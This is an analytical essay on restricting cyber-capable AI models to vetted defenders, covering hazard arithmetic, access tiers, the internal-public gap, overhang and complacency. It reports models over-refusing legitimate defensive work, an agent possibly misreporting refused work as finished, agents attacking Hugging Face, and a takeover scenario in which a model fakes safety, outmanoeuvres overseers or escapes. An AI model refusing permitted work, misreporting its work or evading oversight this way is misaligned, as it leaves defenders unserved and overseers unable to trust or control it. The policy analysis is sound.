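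Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program, and both then often build a working attack. Attackers use it to break in, while defenders use it to convince busy maintainers that the flaw is serious and later to check that the repair blocks it. The rest of their work differs, since defenders write and distribute patches while attackers pick victims and try to stay hidden. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work.

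### Attackers' productivity divided by defenders'

Suppose that the hazard of a serious attack equals the productivity of attackers divided by the productivity of defenders, and that both are 1 today. A new model triples what attackers can do and doubles what defenders can do. These numbers are invented, but attackers probably do gain more at first, because AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them. The hazard then depends on who has the model:

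| Who has the model | Calculation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| Everyone | 3 ÷ 2 | 1.5 |
| Defenders of 60% of the exposure, no attackers | 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 | 0.7 |
| Defenders of 60% of the exposure, all attackers | 0.6 × 3/2 + 0.4 × 3 | 2.1 |
| Attackers only | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 |

Exposure here means a share of the damage attackers could do, not a share of organisations. When Microsoft patches Windows, it also protects hospitals that have never had access to the model.

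Giving the model only to the defenders of 60 percent of the exposure brings the hazard below today's level, provided attackers have nothing comparable. If attackers have an equivalent tool anyway, the same restriction is 40 percent worse than open release, because it slows no attackers and keeps the model from the defenders of the other 40 percent.

Attackers usually get a weaker tool first. If that tool multiplies their productivity by a, the hazard under the restriction is 0.7a, which is below the 1.5 of open release when a is less than about 2.1. An open-weight model that is several months behind may keep a under that threshold, but its successor may push a over it. The restriction would then be worse than open release unless the developer had given more defenders access in the meantime.

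The 0.7 figure also depends on attackers keeping the same targets, but a ransomware gang can move on to whoever is easiest to attack. If attackers with ordinary tools put all their effort into the unprotected 40 percent, and extra attacks there do as much damage as the first ones, the hazard rises back to 1, with the damage shifted from protected organisations to unprotected ones. A spy agency that wants one particular company's secrets can't switch targets.

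### Choosing, adapting and delivering

In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term differential access for shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Besides keeping the model away from attackers, a developer or government has to make defenders more productive and increase the share of the exposure they cover. Ee and Kraprayoon divide this support for defenders into triage, translation and distribution.

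Triage means deciding whom to help first. It can start with organisations that protect many others, such as cloud companies and firms that run security for their customers, or with those where an attack would do the most damage. That damage depends partly on how long repairs would take. Operators may restore a well-protected power grid within hours, while a damaged water plant could be out of service for days. Some products also deserve early attention because so many organisations depend on them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that the four flaws attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in devices meant to keep intruders out at the edge of company networks.

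Translation means turning a model into a tool that a water company, for example, can use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build digital copies of industrial control systems, so that engineers can try a tool without risking a real plant. They also favour abilities that help defenders more than attackers, such as sorting alerts or tracking which programs an organisation runs. OpenAI's Defense Factory, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), is an early product of this kind. Its AI agents take findings from a company's existing security tools, trace each flaw through the code and prepare a patch, which an engineer reviews and tests before using it.

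Distribution means getting the tools to people who can't install them alone. Security companies have little reason to build products for small water utilities, which spend little on security and differ widely from one another. Such organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attackers could change that quickly. Ee and Kraprayoon think governments should send engineers to install the tools and also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, so that companies have a reason to develop them.

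In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo for the US administration, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt criticise the developers' programmes for concentrating on access. Many defenders lack the staff to build a model into their daily work, and Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital or utility that runs day and night can't install every patch, so it needs advice on which flaws matter and what else it can do, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that nobody outside government can repair software that the government wrote for itself.

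### Who qualified in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different positions. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, about 200 organisations by June. OpenAI let security professionals and organisations apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. The two approaches became more alike in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which any customer on a paid plan can apply to join. At the end of November they offered these tiers:

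| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, such as security testing firms | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
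| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Former Glasswing members and a few others, reviewed with the US government | Fewest blocks, including tests of power grids and flight systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments that pass a review | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but not on the strongest general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals on those models too, and special cyber models |

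Anthropic tested the safeguards in each of its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that require a multi-stage attack, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. That 68 percent success rate is nearly the same as the 67.6 percent that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model without any safeguards. Once a firm has Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore relies on having chosen the firm well and on monitoring what it does.

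The companies differ more in how they treat firms that protect others. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits Daybreak access to a customer's own security work. A company that sells security services to fifty small hospitals can't use that access to protect them, although it is the kind of organisation Ee and Kraprayoon would help first. It has to go through a separate partner scheme, which covered more than 35 products and services in September. Anthropic lets testing firms examine any system they have permission to test.

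OpenAI has reasons to be strict, because criminals can steal any approved account. If each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one failure is about 5 percent with 50 members and 86 percent with 2,000. A stolen account is less serious than stolen model weights, since OpenAI can close the account. OpenAI checks each business's identity, requires central sign-on for Red customers and by default accepts requests to its newest cyber model only from registered network addresses. Unlike a bank, a rural water company may have nobody who can set this up.

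Neither company leaves such organisations out on purpose. Infrastructure operators have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, with priority for water and power companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It is also training public-sector and water defenders through an organisation whose members include public hospitals. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that sends engineers to infrastructure operators, starting with power, water, transport and government systems. Neither company named hospitals among its first priorities, though nonprofit hospitals can apply to OpenAI. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water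 systems, so a programme that reached 1,000 of them would cover only about 2%. Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Maintainers and independent researchers can get only the lower tier at either company. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, its lower tier, and reduces refusals only for organisations with Red access. A researcher working alone therefore falls further behind each time OpenAI releases a stronger model.

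Other countries depend on the companies and the US government for access. The government takes part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and Leicht reports that it stopped an earlier expansion of Glasswing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among those with access. The Polish agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the agency confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Router owners in countries without any access could install the same fixes, so a few approved agencies can protect many people abroad, though they will look first at the equipment their own countries use.

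### How often models refuse defenders

Most security staff use ordinary versions of AI models, which sometimes refuse legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests from defenders in a US competition where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

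The models refused some of the most important tasks most often:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing flaws | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Analysing activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who explained that they were defenders, compared with 11.6 percent from those who did not. When the researchers removed these explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. They suspect that the models had learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, because people trying to get past safeguards often make one.

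These rates are probably too high. Refusals were counted by a program that looks for typical phrases, and in a sample of 200 answers it counted 50 percent as refusals where human judges counted 35 percent. One of its phrases is "could be misused for", which might also appear as a warning in a helpful answer. All three models date from 2024, and developers have since added separate classifiers that may block more or fewer requests. Anthropic's test of its tiers doesn't show which, because its challenges were attacks, so blocking them was usually the intended result.

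A refusal barely slows a person down if rewording the request is enough, but an AI agent working alone may stop. Suppose an agent has to respond to a break-in, analyse the malicious software and then secure the system, making one request for each step. At the competition's refusal rates, it would get through all three without a refusal only about 30 percent of the time (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562), if the refusals are independent. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent that has been refused might even report the job as finished.

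Refusals also change the earlier ratio. If a model refuses 44 percent of a defender's requests, and each refusal loses all the help the model would have given, the defender's productivity rises from 1 to 1.56 instead of 2. The hazard under open release is then 1.9 instead of 1.5, because attackers can avoid refusals by using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The loss is smaller when the model offers a safer alternative. In an example from OpenAI's onboarding guide, a model declines to build a working attack on a known flaw but offers a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. That is enough for someone deciding whether to update, but not for someone who has to test a new patch.

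The verification programmes address the problem Campbell and colleagues found with claims of permission. A company that has checked who owns an account doesn't need its model to infer permission from the wording of a request. OpenAI still warns approved customers to expect refusals of higher-risk tasks. In November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cited a TechCrunch report that some researchers thought the limits on Blue access put them at a disadvantage against attackers with unrestricted open-weight models.

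### Why refusals may cost less in biology

How much a restriction hinders defenders depends on how much they need the model. Most of the biological defences that Toner suggests, such as DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment, don't require anyone to ask an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Hospitals can't fix their patients' biological weaknesses the way developers patch software, so they have no use for a tool that finds those weaknesses.

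Suppose a model triples attackers' productivity in biology as well, but raises defenders' productivity only from 1 to 1.1. Withholding it from everyone keeps the hazard at 1, compared with 2.7 under open release. If the restriction fails and attackers get an equivalent model, the hazard is 3, about a tenth higher than under open release. In the cyber example, the same failure makes the hazard 3 instead of 1.5, twice as high as under open release. A developer that is unsure whether rivals will catch up therefore risks much less by restricting a biological capability than a cyber one.

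The argument is weaker for the scientists who develop vaccines and drugs. Toner also wants more research on universal flu vaccines and on drugs that work against many viruses. This research involves detailed questions about how viruses enter cells and escape the immune system, and someone planning an attack might ask the same ones. Like software, DNA screening has flaws that people can find and repair. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite known toxins so that suppliers' screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked on a fix with the software's makers. But they used specialised protein models, so a chatbot that refuses questions about toxins would hardly have slowed the team down.

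Defenders are still easier to exempt from restrictions in biology than in cybersecurity, however useful the models are. Every organisation with a computer has to defend itself against cyberattacks, whereas a vaccine from one laboratory can protect people everywhere. A company could vet a few hundred laboratories and give access to most of the scientists who need a dangerous biological capability for defence. Campbell and colleagues' count has no obvious counterpart in biology, so nobody can say how often models refuse these scientists today.

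### The argument for releasing to everyone

Jaya Baloo, an executive at AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that policymakers misunderstand how attackers and defenders work, and that restrictions widen the gap between rich organisations and everyone else. Her argument does not depend on her commercial interest in the issue.

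Criminals can pick whichever model suits them, remove its safeguards and ignore its terms of use, while defenders mostly have to use what their employer has approved. A developer choosing trusted partners also can't know who will find the next important flaw. It may be a student or an unpaid maintainer in a country the developer hasn't considered. And defenders have a lasting advantage over attackers, because they can test their code before releasing it and one repair closes a flaw to every attacker. If the model eventually makes defenders four times as productive and attackers only three, the hazard under open release falls to three-quarters of today's level, and each month of restriction delays that improvement. On this view, a few dangerous months after release are worth accepting, especially when open-weight models will soon create similar danger anyway.

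The main reply is that attackers would benefit sooner than defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that attackers have direct financial and strategic reasons to use AI and face fewer obstacles. Suppose that attackers become three times as productive on the day of release, while defenders' productivity rises steadily from 1 to 2 over a year. The hazard then averages 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1, over that year, instead of the 1.5 it would be if defenders' productivity doubled immediately. Under a restriction that covers 60 percent of the exposure and leaves attackers without the model, the hazard averages about 0.8, even if the defenders given access learn just as slowly.

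Many defenders might not use the model even if they had it. Suppose the organisations behind the excluded 40 percent have no staff to run it. Open release then helps only the other 60 percent, and the hazard is 0.6 × 3/2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.1. This is the same as under a restriction that attackers have already got around, so the restriction would not make defenders worse off. The case for open release gets stronger as more of the excluded organisations are able to use the model.

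People who accept the argument for open release may still object to publishing weights, because the developer can then no longer block an attacker's account. Leicht agrees that open-weight models might be a good answer to cyber risks but thinks the argument won't persuade the officials who decide.

Companies can also give defenders the results of a model's work without giving them the model. OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, and prepared patches covering 948 potential flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Linux users only have to install the update to benefit, without an account, vetting or AI expertise. This approach works for widely used code that the AI company can read, but not for the private software and unusual equipment of a single port or hospital, whose staff have to do part of the work themselves.

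OpenAI's subsidy may soon show how many such organisations would use a model if they could. The company wants defenders to use up the $1 billion within about six months of September 2026. If water companies and small banks have used most of their share by spring 2027, then lack of access was holding them back, and earlier restrictions probably left them less protected. If much of the money is left over, a wider release would have helped them little without people to install and run the tools.

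## When held-back capabilities arrive in a larger jump

While hospitals and water companies wait for access to a model, its developer already uses it, often to build the next one. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The gap affects total risk because a delay may end in one large jump in publicly available capabilities, leaving defenders to deal with several rounds of improvement at once.

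### How a delay turns into a jump

A delay doesn't have to make the steps larger. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, and each is one unit more capable than the last. The size of the steps depends on how the company releases them:

| What the company does | Largest planned step for the public | Step if a thief publishes the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Releases each model at once | 1 | 0 |
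| Releases each model six months late | 1 | 3 |
| Releases nothing for six months, then the newest model | 3 | Up to 3 |

If a company delays every model by six months, the public still gets the same series of models. The jump in capabilities is larger if the company skips models, or if a theft or a rival's release ends the delay early.

A model can be stolen while a company keeps it to itself. The testing organisation METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do little to prevent this. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS judged that the industry's security was probably too weak to stop attackers such as foreign governments.

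In the earlier example of attackers' and defenders' productivity, the hazard was 1 with the model withheld from everyone, 1.5 with open release and 3 if only attackers had it. Withholding the model therefore has a lower expected hazard than open release only if the chance that stolen copies reach attackers is below 25 percent. Giving access to the defenders of 60 percent of the exposure raises that threshold to 57 percent.

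### The case against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The post appeared in mid-2026, when Mythos Preview had been in internal use for four months.

The argument starts from AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control for its own ends or those of a few people. In this scenario, a company uses a capable model to do AI research, and that model builds a stronger successor, which takes over after release if it can and wants to. The decisive mistake happens before release, inside the company, because the successor's goals depend on the model that built it. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be able to appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Companies and governments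 in a race will also be eager to use it.

Meanwhile, the public and most officials know only the older models. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress suddenly accelerate, which is one reason nobody acts effectively. People outside the company also lose tools for safety research and for coordinating with each other, and the company gains power over everyone else. The author guesses that giving a model to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public release.

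For deliberate misuse by criminals or terrorists, the author's view depends on the time scale:

- Over weeks or months, delaying the first models that could cause a catastrophe probably lowers the danger.
- Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because public releases show people what the risks are and let more defenders prepare.
- In the long run delay is probably harmful. The worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents, and surviving those would depend more on how well society has handled AI in general than on particular cyber or biological defences.

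The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That standard leaves out less extreme harms. An early release would have given criminals a much better tool for building attacks before software maintainers had patched anything. Someone could accept the argument about AI takeover and still think the delay prevented a good deal of cybercrime.

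The author also concedes that public release speeds up rivals' research, and calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release. Competitors can use the model to automate their work or train their own models on its answers. In the earlier example of a developer that copies the leader, immediate release brought the open-weight version forward by four months. Blocking the use of public models for advanced AI research would reduce this effect, and Anthropic has begun to try it. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside.

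The author also concedes that the best protection against misuse might be a permanent lag that keeps the public well behind the defenders (the second row of the table). Maintaining that lag would cost companies a lot of money and take discipline, and if it ever collapsed, society would be less prepared than if it had met each model in turn. The author also accepts that delaying releases could be a first step towards slowing development, and asks people who support delays for that reason to say so.

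### Overhang

A company that stops both training and releasing models keeps the gap between what it has built and what it has released from growing. In a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics of pausing AI argued that this creates a different kind of jump.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that chip makers would keep improving their products during a pause, so developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once when it ended. This unused potential is called overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. She considered sudden jumps especially dangerous because researchers make AI safer by noticing and correcting mistakes, and a jump leaves little time to do this.

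Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, makes the same objection to a six-month pause, which he thinks "simply replaces gradual progress with sudden progress". Matthew Barnett added in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the jump gets larger the longer a pause lasts. People can foresee this, so they may become less and less willing to end the pause.

David Manheim, who supports international limits on AI, replied in the comments under Belrose's essay that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every limit. He wanted a pause to lead into lasting regulation. Belrose answered that he couldn't assume it would.

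*Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) sets out when the overhang argument holds. The limits have to end suddenly or be evaded by developers, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without them. If progress resumes at its old rate, there is no jump, but a leader that paused alone has lost its lead. Two common objections to pausing, that it causes a jump and that it wastes the leader's advantage, weaken each other because the more completely a company can catch up afterwards, the less of its lead it loses.

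Stein-Perlman expects developers to catch up only partly after a pause, because they learn from each large training run how to do the next, and a pause also removes revenue and investment. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that if the largest customers stop training, chip makers have less reason to build factories and fewer people enter the field.

One commenter there disagreed and estimated that the jump after a three-year pause would be about 32,000-fold. Better chips would supply 64 times as much computing power per dollar, better methods would contribute at least another factor of 64, and developers would be willing to spend eight times more. This total depends heavily on the figure for chips. At Belrose's rate, chips improve only 2.3-fold in three years. If methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, the estimate that Carlsmith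 cites, they contribute a factor of 23. With eightfold spending, the total is then about 400, which is still a large jump but roughly 80 times smaller.

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhang, a pause imposed from outside followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A car with a jet engine broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years, though it never quite reached the earlier trend. Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon, partly because governments rarely lift restrictions completely.

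A commenter on Heninger's post suggested American warships as an example, since the US built them in huge numbers after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. Heninger replied that the data were unreliable, and another commenter pointed out that the country was at war at the time.

Pauses imposed from outside are rare, so there have been few chances to observe an overhang. Heninger's evidence also concerns technologies whose development stopped. When a company withholds a finished model, nobody has to catch up, because the stronger model already exists and can spread as soon as someone releases or steals it.

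### What 2026 added to the overhang debate

The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, known as Plan A, revived the argument. Under the proposed deal between the US and China, software progress would pause from about 2030 while both countries kept building computing power, partly for safety research. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), the research group Forethought calculates what would happen if the deal collapsed. Computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

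*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, acknowledges that a badly run slowdown can be worse than none. It cites a colleague's estimate that a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is about 7 percent a year, or 19 percent over the first three years. The proposed remedy is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy its own before the other seized them. Even so, the co-author's personal judgment is that a crude ten-year slowdown has a 50 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20 percent for no slowdown and 95 percent for a well-run one.

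The pauses companies have tried were too short to test any of this. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the company had paused training after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said the pause was two weeks long. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by about 1 percent in that time. Even if a company's computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, it grows by only 5 percent in two weeks.

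*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes a growing chip shortage as demand for AI rises. If people want this many chips to run existing models, a pause in training would reduce demand less than critics of the overhang argument assumed in 2023, and chip makers would probably keep expanding. But the chips would be busy serving customers when the pause ended, so companies would have to take them away from paying users to train larger models.

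### Many small steps or one large one

Advocates of gradual release assume that people adapt through exposure, so dealing with one model better prepares them for the next. They also assume that the damage from a release grows faster than the size of the step. If damage grows with the square of the step, for example, three steps of one unit do 3 units of damage in total, while one step of three units does 9. If damage grew only in proportion to the step, the totals would be the same. The steps also need enough time between them for people to adapt, since three releases in a week are hardly different from one large release.

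The claim would be weaker if organisations that worked with each model in turn coped no better with the next than similar organisations with no experience of the earlier ones, or if people prepared more after a single shock than after years of gradual improvement. Nobody has run the first comparison, but there are some hints from the 2026 releases.

Mozilla's experience supports gradual release. Its engineers had already repaired flaws found with an older Claude model before Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many, and they kept up with the repairs. But Mozilla controls its own code, so this practice may not be the main reason for its success.

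Open-source maintainers adapted less. Their patches for Anthropic's reports rose from roughly 65 a month in Glasswing's first six weeks to about 100 a month afterwards, and some of that increase must come from early reports that they only had time to patch later.

The US government's reaction offers evidence both for and against gradual release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe how, in early June, the White House set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model, and at the end of June it lifted both restrictions. Supporters of gradual release expect a jump to cause this kind of overreaction. But officials had years to watch public models improve and didn't build the capacity to respond, and they acted only after a shock. The delay can hardly have caused the surprise,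 since Anthropic had used the model internally for only six weeks before announcing it. Most of the jump came from the model being unusually good.

Anthropic widened Project Glasswing's group of users in stages, but each new user got the full capability at once, so the rollout also wasn't gradual in the sense this argument requires. A hospital that gets access in October has had six months to read about the model but no practice using it. Staged access lets the developer learn from early users, but it prepares later users only if those lessons reach them.

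### Which delays widen the gap

The gap grows when a developer stops releasing models but keeps training and using them. It doesn't grow when the developer stops everything together, though an overhang may build up if chips and methods keep improving:

| Kind of delay | Effect on the internal-public gap | What could cause a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding finished models while development continues | Grows every month | Theft, a rival's release, or a release that skips models |
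| Managed access | Grows for everyone not on the list | The same events, with listed defenders better prepared |
| Public release with some abilities blocked | Grows only in the blocked abilities | A jailbreak, or an open-weight rival |
| Pausing training and internal use too | Stays the same | Sudden removal of the limits |
| Slowing development and chip production together | Stays the same or shrinks | Developers who evade the limits |

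Some rules apply only at release. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they deploy a frontier model publicly. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists it among the laws that could widen the gap, though a company that prepares its report during training need not lose much time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also criticise policies that focus on deployment, because some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally.

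Rules on internal use have the opposite effect. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that companies do their AI research with nine-month-old models, outsiders could have newer models than the researchers building the next ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, and proposes that companies release them publicly before using them for that research. This would remove the gap where it matters most for takeover, but it would also give attackers the model on the first day.

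Publishing information about a withheld model can make up for some of the exposure people miss by not having access to it. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview when it announced the model. Officials could use such a document to decide which defences to fund, but it would not show software maintainers the flaws in their own programs.

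## When delay breeds complacency

The complacency argument against delay is that people prepare harder when a danger feels close, and delay makes it feel further away. A published description of a withheld model warns officials and companies what is coming, but they may feel less need to act if they know attackers don't have it yet. Defences may therefore improve more slowly during the delay than they would have if attackers already had the capability.

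### How a slower pace changes total risk

Let v be the pace of preparation during the delay, as a share of the pace defenders would keep up if attackers already had the capability. After D months of delay, defenders have done as much as they would have done in v·D months under threat. If every h months of full-pace work halve the hazard, the delay multiplies the area under the hazard curve by

2^(−v·D/h)

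Suppose the hazard starts at 2 percent a month and halves with every six months of full-pace work. With no delay, the chance of disaster is 15.9 percent. With a six-month delay, it depends on v:

| Pace of preparation during the delay | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Full pace (v = 1) | 8.3% |
| Half pace (v = ½) | 11.5% |
| A tenth of full pace (v = 0.1) | 14.9% |
| No preparation (v = 0) | 15.9% |
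| Defences decay (v = −¼) | 18.6% |

Defenders who slow down only during a delay waste some of it, but they end up no worse off than without it. A delay raises total risk only if defences decay during it, for example because officials disband a team or let a stockpile expire, or if defenders keep working slowly after the release because they no longer believe the warnings. In the half-pace case, the whole benefit of the delay disappears if defenders work at 71 percent of full pace after the release.

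Complacency is different from ordinary slowness. A hospital with one overworked technician may take a year to replace its old computers whether or not criminals have a new tool. Its v is 1, because an attack wouldn't make it any faster. A complacent hospital could do the work in three months but takes a year because nothing seems urgent. Telling them apart requires checking whether the same organisation, with the same staff and the same kind of task, speeds up when the danger becomes real or someone sets a deadline.

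### Software makers with and without a deadline

Software makers come close to providing this test, because the person who reports a flaw can change the pressure on them without changing the work of fixing it. A maker that learns of a flaw privately, with no deadline, is in much the same position as a defender during an open-ended delay, because it knows about the danger and expects that attackers don't.

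Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publishing a software flaw made a vendor that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If this likelihood stays constant over time and vendors patch half of their unpublished flaws within 60 days, they would patch half of the published ones within about 24 days.

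People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, however. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post reanalysing the team's data, found that vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than published ones in 2001 to 2003. This may be because researchers report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fix those first. The blogger's model, which adjusts for severity, also links private reports to faster patches, and only its 2003 figures point to slower ones. The blogger concluded that patches for private reports took 35 percent longer on average, but the model estimates how fast patches appear, so its positive figure for private reports means they came sooner. The blogger also calls the model's fit very poor, so these data neither confirm nor refute the published result.

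Better evidence comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let software makers set the timetable for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Since 2014, the team has given makers 90 days to fix each flaw and then published the details, whether or not a fix exists. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under this rule and published only 95 of them without a fix.

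In 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for makers that promise to release a fix within it. Of 1,927 flaws, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days, which left 298. If they had kept fixing the same average share of open flaws each day, they would have fixed about 75 of those in the next 14 days, but they fixed 238. Some of those fixes were probably waiting for a scheduled monthly update, but the bunching still suggests that many makers work towards Google's publication date.

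Makers also became faster over time. Schoen (2022), of Project Zero, reports that the average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws from 2019 to 52 days for flaws from 2021. He cautions that the numbers are small and that the team may have examined different products. The Zero-Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, cut its disclosure deadline from 180 days to 120 after studying nine years of its data, according to Lemos (2015), in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that makers also patched faster under pressure from legislation.

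Makers responded to the threat of publication on a fixed date, but hardly at all to a reward for finishing early. In 2020 Project Zero promised to keep every flaw secret for the full 90 days, even if the maker fixed it sooner, so that finishing early would give users more time to install the fix. A year later, Willis (2021), who managed the policy, reported no significant change in how long makers took.

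Deadlines have drawbacks too. Willis (2020) worried that makers in a hurry would repair the reported flaw but not its underlying cause, so that attackers could revive their exploits with small changes. Microsoft complained in 2015 when Google published a flaw two days before a scheduled fix. Google has also acknowledged that some makers put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. When they do, part of the improvement comes from delaying other fixes, and total risk falls by less than Project Zero's figures suggest.

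But more time doesn't guarantee better work. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models the choice of deadline for disclosing a software flaw. In the model, software makers usually release patches later than would be best for society, because they bear only part of the damage, and a longer period of secrecy doesn't always lead to a better patch.

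### Levees and lucky escapes

Flood protection shows how defences can decay while people feel safe. In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White noticed that people built more homes and businesses behind new levees, so a flood that broke through did more damage than before. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) compared two towns and two rural areas with different levels of flood protection along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where the government built a levee on one bank in the 1960s and maintained it only in some places. Population had grown most where protection was strongest. When the river flooded in 2017, a larger share of people died in the better protected areas. Four places are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in how the water arrived, but protection did not guarantee fewer deaths.

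Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni (2018) found a similar pattern across countries in satellite images of lights at night. After damaging floods, people in countries with weak flood protection tended to resettle further from rivers, while people in countries with strong protection stayed and rebuilt. Staying may be sensible if the levees hold, but it makes people more dependent on them.

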